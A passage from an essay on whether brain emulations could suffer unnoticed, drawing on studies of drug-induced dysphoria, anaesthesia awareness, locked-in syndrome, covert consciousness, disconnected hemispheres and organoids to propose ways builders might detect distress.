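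Simmons and Dashtipour (2015), in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a man who became depressed within 90 seconds of stimulation and recovered as soon as they changed the setting. On a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 39, he scored 15 before, 19 during and 6 after. His score rose by only 4 points and then fell by 13, perhaps partly from relief. Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues (2009), in *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation*, report on a man who felt severe fear each time they tested one spot. After the operation he had a depression that no treatment helped until a switch to a different electrode contact abruptly ended it.

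Reactions this sudden are rare among the many thousands of people who have had such electrodes, and stimulating most spots near the substantia nigra doesn't cause despair. But these patients felt despair without any loss, illness or thought to prompt it, and their minds were otherwise working. An error in a very small part of an emulation's brain could put it in the same position.

### Changes that leave mood alone

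Mood doesn't simply follow the level of serotonin or dopamine, because lowering either doesn't make everyone sad. Researchers can lower serotonin by giving people a drink that contains every amino acid except tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. Tryptophan in the blood falls by well over half within hours, and the brain makes less serotonin. Similar methods reduce dopamine. In 2007 Henricus Ruhé and his colleagues pooled the studies and found that depletion didn't lower mood in healthy people in general. It lowered mood slightly in those with a family history of depression, and more in people who had recovered from depression.

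Reserpine, an old blood-pressure drug, empties the brain's stores of dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline. Reports that it made patients depressed helped inspire the theory that a shortage of these chemicals causes depression. But Healy and Farquhar point out that the first randomised trial of reserpine in psychiatry found it helped anxious and depressed patients. They suggest that the patients who did badly may have had akathisia.

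These results are reassuring about small errors. They are weaker evidence about leaving a modulator out, because a tryptophan-free drink lowers serotonin for only a few hours and never to near zero. The dopamine findings are consistent with the effects of haloperidol, since healthy people's mood seems to stay stable after a partial loss of dopamine signalling but worsen after a large one.

Some neuromodulator changes are pleasant. When ten of the dysphoric volunteers on haloperidol got an injection of procyclidine, which blocks acetylcholine, nine recovered, and two of these became euphoric. One called it "wonderful stuff" and wanted to know where to get it. Procyclidine tablets gave little help to the volunteers who took them for restlessness caused by droperidol. Other changes cause indifference. Some of Healy and Farquhar's volunteers stopped caring whether they did well on the tests,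 and a few said this wasn't unpleasant as long as they could lie in bed and nobody expected anything of them.

### Would anyone notice?

Healy and Farquhar questioned their volunteers directly during the tests, and only two of the 20 reported any discomfort. The other 18 said later that they had been acutely restless, impatient or dysphoric at the time. Some hadn't wanted to seem suggestible, and some had hoped the feeling would go away if they ignored it. People who lived with them thought a few looked calmer than usual that evening, though they were seething inside. So an emulation that seems calm and says it is fine when asked could still be very unhappy.

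Belmaker and Wald could not act unless somebody made a demand of them. An emulation in the same condition could be hard to spot, because engineers will test emulations by giving them tasks. It would do the tasks slowly and otherwise do nothing and ask for nothing, which a busy engineer might consider ideal in a test subject.

Firing rates may not help much in detecting missing dopamine. A human midbrain contains roughly half a million dopamine neurons, or about one in every 170,000 neurons in the brain, so they could all fall silent without visibly changing the average rate. The effects elsewhere in the brain would be larger, but tuning tends to hide them. If missing dopamine made the striatum too active, the builders would probably adjust other settings until its activity looked right, and the lobster model shows that many combinations of settings can pass such a test. Nobody knows whether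 correcting the activity this way would also remove the misery.

Even an emulation that complained might be wrong about why it was miserable and mislead its builders. Half of the dysphoric volunteers on droperidol knew that a drug had set off their misery but still believed the misery revealed something about them. An emulation could easily decide that it was miserable because it was a copy, or had lost its body and family. Because those are reasonable things to be miserable about, its builders might comfort it for weeks before checking its dopamine settings.

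Having the emulation compare settings would work better than questioning it. The builders could run it at several settings and ask it to choose between them, as an optician does with lenses, though some of the settings might be unpleasant. They could also let it pause itself and count how often it did so. In the haloperidol study, the volunteers' early departures were a better sign of trouble than anything the investigators could see.

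### Bad more often than good?

The table gives rough answers from drugs and disease for five of the systems a builder would have to set.

| System | Too weak or missing | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Restlessness, low mood, loss of initiative | Euphoria, then paranoia |
| Serotonin | Usually no change in mood | Warmth and euphoria with some drugs, agitation in overdose |
| Acetylcholine | Sometimes euphoria, then confusion | Low mood and nausea |
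| Mu opioid receptors | Usually nothing noticeable, unless the person is used to opioids | Euphoria and drowsiness |
| Kappa opioid receptors | Little or nothing noticeable | Low mood, distorted perception |

The effects in the right-hand column are mixed, with about as much pleasure as misery at moderate doses. The true balance may be worse, because people seek out drugs that feel good and companies tend to abandon those that make volunteers miserable. The middle column contains very little pleasure, and it matters more because early builders are much more likely to leave a modulator out than to supply too much. Judging by that column, neutral or bad results are more likely than good ones. Dopamine is the most worrying entry, because a large shortage makes people miserable and leaves them clear-headed enough to know it.

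Several errors at once could add up or partly cancel out, as when procyclidine relieved the effects of haloperidol. Losing acetylcholine as well as dopamine might leave an emulation too confused to feel coherent misery, though delirious patients are often frightened.

If the builders can't find the right dopamine level, a little too much would probably be kinder than far too little. But an emulation with an artificially raised mood would not report its other faults reliably. People on morphine sometimes say that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them, and others don't mention the pain at all.

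## Awareness without movement

Nearly every check suggested so far requires the emulation to do something, such as answer a question, choose between dopamine settings or pause itself. An emulation could be fully awake and fail all of these checks because its motor output doesn't work, so its brain's commands to move have no effect outside it.

Builders could easily fail to connect an emulated brain to its virtual body properly. A human brain drives the muscles through the lower brainstem and spinal cord, which early builders may well omit. They would then have to work out the person's intended movements from activity in the cortex, much as Eon's team steers its virtual fly by reading a few hand-picked neurons. If they read the wrong neurons, or a bug dropped the result, the virtual body would lie still while the brain carried on as normal. Some surgical patients and some people with brain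 injuries have likewise been aware but unable to move.

### Awake on the operating table

A general anaesthetic usually includes one drug to make the patient unconscious and others to control pain. In 46% of general anaesthetics in the UK, the anaesthetist also gives a drug that paralyses the muscles, which makes it easier to insert a breathing tube and to operate. If the drug that keeps the patient unconscious runs out or never reaches the blood, a paralysed patient can be awake and unable to tell anyone.

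Anaesthetists in the UK and Ireland ran the largest study of awareness during general anaesthesia, the fifth National Audit Project. For a year, according to Cook and Pandit's *NAP5 Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2014), local coordinators covering every public hospital reported each new patient who said they had been awake under an anaesthetic, however long ago it had happened (62 years in one case). A panel reviewed 300 reports in full and accepted 141 as certain, probable or possible cases.

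A parallel survey estimated that about 2.8 million general anaesthetics were given each year, so patients reported awareness about once in every 19,600 anaesthetics. Cook and Pandit, in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, found a rate of 1 in 8,200 among patients who had received a paralysing drug (155 cases), compared with 1 in 136,000 among those who hadn't (11 cases). These counts include a few intensive-care patients and people who received the wrong drug.

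The simplest explanation for the difference is that patients who can move give the anaesthetist a warning. In *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, a chapter of the audit's report, Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo describe a young patient who sat up on the operating table before minor surgery and tried to grab the surgeon. The team quickly gave more anaesthetic, and the patient later remembered only a dream of sitting up in the operating theatre. A paralysed patient in the same state might have stayed awake for the operation. Other signs are a poor substitute for movement. In a review of 271 cases of awareness, only 20% of the patients had a fast heartbeat and 18% had high blood pressure.

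In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Pandit, Wang and Andrade found that about half the patients in the audit (70 of 138) were distressed during the episode. Moderate or severe lasting harm, such as flashbacks, nightmares or a fear of hospitals, affected 57 patients (41%). It followed in 55 of the 70 distressed patients and in only 2 of the other 68. Most episodes lasted less than five minutes, and patients who thought theirs had lasted longer weren't clearly more distressed.

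The other half described the experience neutrally. One patient overheard the surgeons discussing where to cut and was interested rather than worried. But all these people remembered being awake and told somebody, and most patients who wake during an operation probably don't remember it or report it.

### Awake and forgotten

The isolated forearm technique can detect awareness as it happens. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of that hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze the hand.

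In a study published in 2017, Robert Sanders and his colleagues did this with 260 patients just after inserting the breathing tube. Twelve patients (4.6%) squeezed on command, and five of them squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Sanders's group considered its figure conservative, according to *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia can teach us about consciousness. In 2023 Richard Lennertz, Sanders and others reported that 37 (11%) of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 responded.

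All these patients had received paralysing drugs, so the fair comparison is with the audit's rate of 1 in 8,200. Sanders's rate is nearly 400 times higher and Lennertz's about 900 times higher. The results are compatible because the audit counted only people who woke, formed a memory, kept it and volunteered it. Low doses of anaesthetic can prevent memories, as midazolam does. When researchers instead ask patients standard questions after surgery, one or two in a thousand remember being awake, roughly thirty times the audit's overall rate. Cook and Pandit suggest that some patients stay silent because the experience seemed trivial, and others because it was too traumatic to talk about. The two forearm studies also tested people just after a tube was inserted into their windpipe, when waking is especially likely.

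It is less clear what the patients who squeeze are feeling. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that they hardly ever use the free hand to call for help, move only when told to, and don't seem to develop anxiety afterwards, even if they remember the command. He doesn't treat their squeezes as proof of consciousness. Lennertz's team also tried nonsense sentences. Thirteen patients responded only to the real command and four only to the nonsense, so some of the movements may be simple reactions to a voice.

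Pandit's doubts are reasonable, but five patients signalled pain when asked, and that is hard to dismiss. They may have been like Belmaker and Wald on haloperidol, who could act when someone demanded it but not on their own initiative. An emulation with a working hand might likewise lie still in pain until someone asked it a question.

Builders also shouldn't trust hospital anaesthesia monitors, which convert the brain's electrical activity into a score from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery, but Pandit cites an experiment in which paralysed, fully awake volunteers scored as low as 44. One likely reason is that electrical activity from the scalp muscles can raise the score, and paralysis removes it. An emulation has no scalp muscles, so these monitors might classify it as unconscious when it was awake.

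### What frightened the patients

Of the patients in the audit who were distressed by waking during surgery, 67% were upset mainly by the paralysis, and only 11% complained of pain without mentioning paralysis. Some patients suffer because surgery hurts, and 17 of the 22 who felt both pain and paralysis were distressed.

Drug errors separate the effects of paralysis from those of pain more clearly. Cook, O'Connor and Mackay, in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, describe 17 such errors. In most, a patient received a paralysing drug before any anaesthetic, and nearly all happened before surgery began. Fifteen patients felt paralysed and 11 were distressed, but only one felt pain. Seven (41%) suffered severe lasting harm, compared with about a quarter of the patients whose awareness during anaesthesia the panel had rated certain or probable. The typical patient thought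 the paralysis had lasted about a minute.

In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith had himself paralysed. Doctors had begun using curare, a plant extract that paralyses muscles, and some suspected that it also made patients unconscious. Smith's colleagues gave him enough of its active ingredient to stop every muscle he could control, and breathed for him with a machine. He stayed conscious and could afterwards describe what they had said and done. According to Pandit, he also reported breathlessness, choking and unease, even though he was getting plenty of air and knew why he couldn't move.

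Later volunteers give a similar impression. Pandit, Wang and Andrade cite experiments in which people who expected paralysis tolerated it, although feeling unable to breathe tended to distress them. Pandit's 2025 paper instead cites volunteer studies as evidence that trying and failing to move is distressing in itself. An emulation might have both problems or only one, because air hunger depends on the signals its builders send to its brainstem.

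Many patients in the audit also didn't know what was happening. Two thought they were dead, and others believed they were having a stroke or would never move again. One patient felt abdominal pain and paralysis for a few minutes but wasn't very worried about the paralysis, because they knew that "you were supposed to be paralysed during the operation". Another received a paralysing drug by mistake and feared a stroke until the anaesthetist said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it". That patient had flashbacks for two or three days but little lasting trouble afterwards.

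Pandit, Wang and Andrade conclude that understanding seems to protect people. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly individual stories, and calm people may find it easier to work out what is going on. An earlier Swedish study they cite suggests the protection is far from complete. Of 46 patients who had been aware, 80% felt they had understood what was happening, and 65% had an acute emotional reaction such as fear, panic or helplessness, so both must have been true of at least 45%.

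Pandit's 2025 paper proposes a mechanism, based on work by the neuroscientist Ray Guillery. When lower parts of the brain command a movement, they also send a copy of the command to the cortex. The senses then show whether the movement happened. If it did, the cortex can ignore it. If it didn't, the cortex becomes more alert and issues stronger commands. In a completely paralysed person every command fails, so this response keeps growing. A patient with one free hand has a smaller mismatch between commands and movements, which would explain why forearm studies leave little trauma.

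Nobody has tested this theory on awake surgical patients, and Pandit overstates one piece of evidence for it when he writes that lasting trauma occurs only after paralysing drugs. The audit's chapter on those drugs lists four well-established cases in unparalysed patients, one of whom had severe lasting harm. The theory predicts that the worst arrangement for an emulation would be a virtual body that sends a full set of signals but never moves, because the senses would confirm every failure to move.

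An emulation that can't move might be better off with no body signals at all. In 2006 Simon Gandevia and his colleagues blocked both feeling and movement in volunteers' hands. When the volunteers tried to bend the wrist, they felt the hand move, although it stayed still. An emulation with no sensory input might likewise feel its phantom body move when it tried to move. If so, builders who connected the sense of touch before movement worked would make things worse.

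### Years without movement

People with locked-in syndrome have lost far more movement, for far longer, than anyone in the audit. The syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, which cuts the pathways to the muscles but leaves the person conscious. Most patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and use these movements to answer questions and spell out words.

In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 72% of 65 patients said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But 58% wouldn't want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia. In a separate study that compared 39 patients' answers in 2007 and 2013, quality of life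 had stayed the same or improved for nearly 75%. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that carers and relatives tend to assume these patients' lives are worse than the patients themselves report.

Bruno's group had invited 168 people. Of the 91 who replied, 26 left out answers about their quality of life, which left the 65. The 47 who called themselves happy are therefore 28% of those invited. If everyone who gave no answer had been happy, the figure would be 89%. People who are miserable, exhausted or without a patient helper seem less likely to finish a questionnaire with their eyelids, so 72% is probably too high. Many also have to answer through a carer they depend on. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49% of 51 participants had pain,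 and most of those said they hadn't told the clinical staff.

Surveys also miss people who have lost even their eye movements, as can happen late in motor neurone disease. A 2017 paper claimed that four such patients could answer yes-or-no questions through changes in blood flow in the brain, and that they were content. The journal retracted it two years later. In 2022 researchers, including some from the 2017 study, described a man in this state who learned to spell through electrodes implanted in his brain. He asked for goulash soup and invited his small son to watch a film with him. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and he had agreed to the implant while he could still move his eyes.

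Locked-in patients who have not yet been diagnosed are the people most like an emulation whose builders don't know it is conscious. In 2005 Steven Laureys and his colleagues reported that it took more than two and a half months on average for anyone to realise that the patient was conscious, and in some cases four to six years. Julia Tavalaro, an American who had a stroke in 1966, spent about six years in hospital before a speech therapist noticed that she could answer with her eyes. Her memoir, *Look Up for Yes*, is an angry account of those years. Bruno's group found that people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, but surveys of long-standing patients reflect life after somebody has noticed that they are conscious.

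### Following commands in a scanner

Some patients who can't move even their eyes on request can still follow instructions in their heads. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the first clear case, from 2006. Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman five months after a severe head injury. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which people open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. When Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her home, her brain activity changed as it does in healthy people doing the same tasks.

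Yelena Bodien and her colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024). They studied 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres, using brain scans, electrical recordings or both. Among the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) followed them in their brain activity. Among the 112 who visibly followed commands, only 43 (38%) also did so in their brain activity.

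The second result makes the first more worrying, because the test missed 62% of the people who visibly followed commands. If it also missed 62% of those who could follow them only covertly, then about 65% of the unresponsive patients had that ability (25% divided by 38%). This estimate is very rough, since the patients weren't a random sample and the two groups had different injuries. Many unresponsive patients probably do feel nothing, but failing the test is weak evidence that a particular patient is one of them.

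*Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that we shouldn't assume covertly aware patients are suffering terribly, partly because surveys find that locked-in patients are often happy. Outsiders' intuitions about these lives are unreliable, but the locked-in people surveyed can communicate, and covertly aware patients mostly can't. The two groups also have different brain injuries. A covertly aware patient who can't form memories might discover the paralysis again and again, and an explanation would help only until they forgot it.

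There is very little direct testimony about pain from patients who are aware but cannot move. In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for twelve years, whether he was in pain. They asked him to imagine one activity for yes and another for no, and his brain activity indicated that he was not. Until then, his doctors had cared for him without knowing the answer.

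### An emulation that nobody has told

The table compares these groups with an emulation that wakes without working output and without anyone having explained why.

| Group | Knew why they couldn't move? | Could communicate? | How it felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit patients who felt paralysed | Some did | No | 61% distressed |
| Patients given the wrong drug | Mostly not at first | No | 65% distressed |
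| Smith in 1947 | Yes | Until his last muscles failed | Breathlessness, choking, unease |
| Locked-in patients who answered Bruno's survey | Yes | Yes | 28% unhappy |
| Covertly aware patients | Unknown | Almost never | Unknown |
| Untold emulation | Only if it guessed | No | Unknown |

Losing movement does not seem to be unbearable in itself, since most of Bruno's respondents called themselves happy. The locked-in patients in the survey knew what had happened to them and could get answers from other people, while the audit patients could not get answers. It is hard to tell how much each advantage matters because patients nearly always have both or neither. Smith's experience suggests that a feeling of suffocation can make paralysis unpleasant even for someone who has a full explanation.

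An emulation of a volunteer would have one advantage over many surgical patients, since it might remember the plan and guess that the silence meant a software fault. But it could also wrongly conclude, like the two patients in the audit, that it was dead. The memory of volunteering might not survive the scan, and an emulation of someone whose family arranged the procedure after a sudden death would have no such memory.

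An emulation without senses would be worse off than the audit patients in other ways. The patients usually heard voices or felt hands touching them, and most were awake for less than five minutes. The emulation would have no sensations to interpret, and on a fast machine it could experience days in an hour of real time.

Reassurance would also have to match the emulation's speed. The anaesthetist's sentence about knowing what was happening takes perhaps three seconds to say, but an emulation running a hundred times too fast would hear it as five minutes of unrecognisable droning if it were played unaltered. The builders should record an explanation in advance, convert it to the right speed, and play it as soon as the emulation might be awake, repeating it in case the emulation doesn't remember it. The audit recommends warning patients before surgery that they may briefly find themselves unable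 to move, and people who volunteer for scanning should get the same warning.

The builders could also adapt the isolated forearm technique. Before trying to get a whole body working, they could connect one simple output, such as a hand that can squeeze, and ask at regular intervals whether the emulation is in pain. As a backup, they could ask it to imagine playing tennis and look at its motor areas directly, which should be easier than scanning a patient. A clear response would be strong evidence of understanding, but the lack of one would prove little.

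None of this would help a mouse, which will probably be the first mammal that anyone emulates. A mouse can't remember volunteering or understand a recording, and no one can ask it to squeeze. Rules for animal research generally forbid operating on an animal that has had a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic, because it could be in pain and unable to show it. The closest equivalent for an emulated mouse would be to get its movements working before running any test that might hurt it.

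## Whether isolated pieces of a brain could feel distress

The first emulation of any mammal will probably cover only part of its brain, because a patch of cortex or a brainstem takes less scanning and computing than a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom leave such partial emulations out of their ranking. An isolated piece of brain has no eyes, skin or muscles, so it would be even more cut off from the world than a paralysed patient. It may also lack whatever a brain needs to feel anything.

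### Islands of awareness

In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) asked whether brain tissue could be conscious if it received nothing from the body or the outside world and sent nothing out. They call consciousness in such tissue an island of awareness. Covertly aware patients who imagine playing tennis in a scanner are not examples, because they can hear the instructions.

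A whole brain can be almost entirely cut off from the body and the outside world. In severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain, which can stop all movement and most sensation. Patients may look brain-dead, yet their brains' electrical activity is normal or only slightly slow, and some later remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. Ketamine can also cut people off from their bodies, and the experiences it causes are sometimes terrifying. So disconnection doesn't prevent distress, at least in a whole brain.

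Bayne and his colleagues discuss three candidates for islands of awareness: brains kept alive outside the skull, which researchers have partly achieved with pigs; lab-grown clumps of human neurons; and a cerebral hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain. The disconnected hemisphere is the best analogue for a partial emulation because it developed inside a person who could feel.

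### A hemisphere on its own

Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy, mostly in children. Surgeons cut the diseased hemisphere's connections to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere so its seizures can't spread, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The children manage surprisingly well with the other hemisphere. One boy went on to an ordinary high school and speaks three languages.

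Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who were between 2 and 11 years old before surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the back part of one in the other three. While the children were awake, 19 electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity, once in the year before surgery and once between seven months and three years after it.

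The researchers measured the strength of waves slower than 2 a second, and also how quickly the strength of the signal falls as the frequency f rises. Roughly,

P(f) = c × f^β

where P is the power at that frequency and c is a constant. If β is −1, power halves each time the frequency doubles, and if β is −3, it falls to an eighth. In earlier studies, β became more negative in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. It also correctly picked out people who were conscious but cut off, such as those dreaming on ketamine.

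After surgery, slow waves became stronger and β more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, while the other hemisphere didn't change significantly. The team compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who had napped in a clinic. The connected hemispheres looked awake, but the disconnected cortex looked as if it was in deep sleep, between the second and third of the three stages of non-REM sleep, even though the children were awake.

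The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other hemisphere, but it didn't slow down. So the slowing probably comes from losing the thalamus and brainstem, not the rest of the cortex.

### Could it be dreaming?

During a slow wave, large groups of cortical neurons briefly fall silent together, which disrupts the exchange of signals that is necessary for consciousness according to many theories. But people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep. In the studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from non-REM sleep said they had experienced nothing 22% to 50% of the time. In a recent survey of the deepest stage, the figure was about 70%. If an isolated hemisphere were like a deeply sleeping brain, it would have perhaps a 30% chance of experiencing something at any moment.

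The true chance is probably lower. The isolated cortex had no sleep spindles (short bursts of activity generated by the thalamus), and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep. Sleepers with weak, shallow slow waves and few spindles tend to report no dreams. But people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and obviously conscious. Colombo and colleagues conclude only that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced, which seems right.

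Their method also left out the moments that matter most for distress, because they discarded every stretch of recording with epileptic activity and chose only children whose surgery had worked well. Isolated hemispheres can still have seizures. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) lists ongoing seizure activity in the disconnected hemisphere as one reason for excluding patients. Nobody knows whether such a seizure feels like anything, and a partial emulation with too little inhibition could be in much the same state.

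Brain scans give more ambiguous evidence. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and analysed the eight whose isolated hemispheres were intact enough. They studied the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in the network's main regions still rose and fell together about as much as in healthy people. Bauer and colleagues call the network necessary for consciousness, but not proof of it.

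The network may not even be necessary for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that it survives in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that it can break down in psychedelic states full of vivid experience. The scans also measure blood flow, which the two hemispheres share. In one of Blauwblomme's two patients, an apparent connection between the isolated hemisphere and the cerebellum came through the blood vessels. The electrical recordings are better evidence, and they suggest that the hemisphere is unconscious or barely conscious.

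### Slabs of cortex, and how to wake them

Experiments on cats suggest that cortex enters a sleep-like state when it is isolated. Igor Timofeev and his colleagues cut under small areas of cortex to separate them from the rest of the brain. A slab measuring 10 by 6 millimetres was silent most of the time and became active once every 10 to 33 seconds. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second, much like a sleeping brain. Synapses release a little transmitter at random even in silent cortex, and Timofeev's group thought that activity starts when enough of these releases coincide. A bigger slab has more neurons, so such coincidences are more likely.

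The pieces of cortex that people simulate today are much smaller than either slab. If an emulated piece behaved like living tissue and had no input, it would probably be silent or asleep, and there would be little reason to worry about it.

But researchers who want to know how people see would have little use for a silent or sleeping piece of cortex. To make it act as it does in a waking brain, they would add a steady artificial current, as modellers have done with the Blue Brain block. Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility that, if isolated living cortex sleeps only because it has lost its drive from the brainstem, replacing that drive might restore "some form of consciousness".

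Whether an artificial current could make an isolated piece of cortex conscious depends on what the brainstem contributes. The brainstem may cause consciousness without being part of its physical basis, in which case an artificial current could replace it. Or brainstem activity may be part of that physical basis, in which case no current fed into the cortex could replace it. Nobody knows which is right, so the sleeping hemispheres are good evidence about whether an emulated piece of cortex is conscious if its builders leave it alone, but much weaker evidence if they have tuned it to look awake.

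Builders could check an isolated piece for awareness with a method that Bayne and colleagues describe for people, in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the brain's response is. Responses are simple and repetitive in dreamless sleep but complex in people who are awake, dreaming or on ketamine. In an emulation, this would take a few lines of code. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a reply from researchers at GIGA in Liège, raises the worry that such a test might detect complex activity in the cortex without any awareness. The cut-off scores also come from whole human brains, so a low score would reassure me more than a high one would alarm me.

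### Two hemispheres that share a brainstem

Split-brain surgery is less drastic. It cuts the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres, but leaves both connected to the brainstem. Experiments show that information shown to one hemisphere is then often unavailable to the other, although patients still feel like one person. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of sleep in such patients, found that losing the callosum as an adult isn't enough to let one hemisphere sleep while the other stays awake.

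Emotion seems to cross between the hemispheres more easily than pictures do. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described showing the right hemisphere of a patient known as V.P. a film of one person throwing another into a fire. Her left hemisphere, which controlled her speech, couldn't say what the film was about, but she said she felt scared and guessed that the room or Gazzaniga was making her nervous. The fear may have reached her left hemisphere through deeper structures that both hemispheres share, or through some fibres of the callosum that scans later showed her surgeons had missed.

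An emulation could easily lose its corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres, because the fibres are thin and cross a long stretch of tissue. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, so builders who asked the emulation how it felt would get the left hemisphere's answer. If both hemispheres shared a working brainstem, the answer would probably reflect distress in either of them, though the stated reason could be wrong. If the brainstem was missing too, the right hemisphere could be suffering while the left truthfully said it felt fine.

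### Brain organoids and precaution

Organoids are small balls of tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells and that copy some features of a developing brain. They have never been part of a body. Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, reports that organoids can respond to light and, when connected to a spinal cord, make a muscle contract. At ten months, some organoids have electrical activity resembling that of some premature babies. This is suggestive, but organoids have no blood vessels to feed their inner layers, and their regions aren't arranged as they are in a brain.

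Slides published by the US National Academies describe how people may mistakenly think a brain organoid is conscious because it superficially resembles a human brain, or mistakenly deny that it is conscious because it superficially differs from one. People could make the same mistakes about a partial emulation, especially if it came with a convincing animated body.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning argued in 2021 that the precautionary principle should apply to organoids, as it does in some countries to animals whose sentience is uncertain. Roughly, if an organoid develops a structure that a serious theory of consciousness says is enough for feeling, researchers should protect it without waiting for the theory to be widely accepted. In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch suggests that such protection should begin when an organoid has a working brainstem that regulates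 arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking.

The difficulty is deciding which theories are serious. Integrated information theory, taken literally, implies that quite simple grids of connected parts have some consciousness, and protecting all of those would be absurd. But the principle is useful for partial emulations, because their builders choose which structures to include. Someone who wants to study vision doesn't need a brainstem and loses very little by leaving it out.

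### Children without a cortex

Most neuroscientists think that feeling depends on the cortex. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues instead that consciousness arises in the upper brainstem, in a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the forebrain. This system combines information about the animal's surroundings, needs and possible actions, and selects the next action. On his view, the cortex makes experience much richer, but the brainstem can support a simpler kind without it.

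His first piece of evidence comes from Penfield, who had found no pain centre in the cortex, and his colleague Herbert Jasper. In about 750 operations on patients with epilepsy, they could remove large areas of cortex without interrupting consciousness. But this shows only that no single area is essential, since the patients always had plenty of cortex left.

Children with hydranencephaly are missing most of their cortex, usually because it wasted away after a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors routinely classify them as vegetative. In a 1999 report, Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four such children, whom they had examined at home once the children's other medical problems were under control, and judged all four to be conscious.

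Merker joined an internet group for the parents and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In 2004 he also spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children smiled and laughed, and cried or arched their backs when something upset them. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys and tunes. Some learned to work a switch that turned on a favourite toy. They also had absence seizures, and their parents could easily tell when a child was "off talking with the angels" and when she was back.

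Many of these children have some cortex left, which could explain the behaviour. Merker replies that the children usually hear better than they see, although the surviving cortex is often visual and rarely auditory. He also cites a girl described in 1926 who had no working tissue above the brainstem and still smiled.

Coenen (2007) objects in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* that although the midbrain is crucial for being awake, being awake isn't the same as having experiences. Vegetative patients also open their eyes, and some grimace or smile. Merker's sample isn't neutral either, since parents who join a support group and travel to Disney World are probably those whose children respond most. I still think Merker's evidence makes it quite likely that these children feel something, because their reactions are flexible and fit the situation. It would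 be reckless to assume that they don't. Parents told Merker that medical staff were sometimes surprised to be asked for pain relief for a child who was crying during a procedure.

The children may be a poor guide to emulations, because adults who lose most of their cortex on both sides typically end up in a vegetative state. Merker's explanation is that an adult brainstem has come to depend on input from the cortex, so losing that input disrupts the brainstem too. An emulated brainstem would normally be copied from an adult, so it would be more like the adult patients' brainstems than the children's. But its builders could supply the missing input artificially, and then it might work as well as the children's brainstems, or better.

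### Terror from the midbrain

The periaqueductal grey, a column of cells around a narrow fluid channel in the midbrain, helps to control defensive reactions. According to the review *Panic Disorder*, patients who were awake when surgeons stimulated it reported terror, a feeling that they were about to die and a wish to flee. Their hearts pounded, and they stopped breathing or breathed too fast.

Very few spots in the cortex do anything like this. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites a study of the temporal lobe in which fear made up 84% of emotional responses. Most of the fear came from stimulating the amygdala or the hippocampus, and little from the outer cortex. Even stimulating the amygdala doesn't reliably produce a feeling. Emory Health Sciences describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated it on one side in nine patients.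 Only one noticed anything, though the others' heart rates fell and their hands sweated more. The body can therefore show signs of arousal while the person feels nothing unusual, which is a good reason not to judge what an emulation feels by its simulated heart rate.

The reports of terror don't prove that the midbrain itself feels terror. All those patients had a cortex, and the terror may have arisen there in response to signals from the midbrain, much as pinching a toe hurts only while the toe is connected to the brain.

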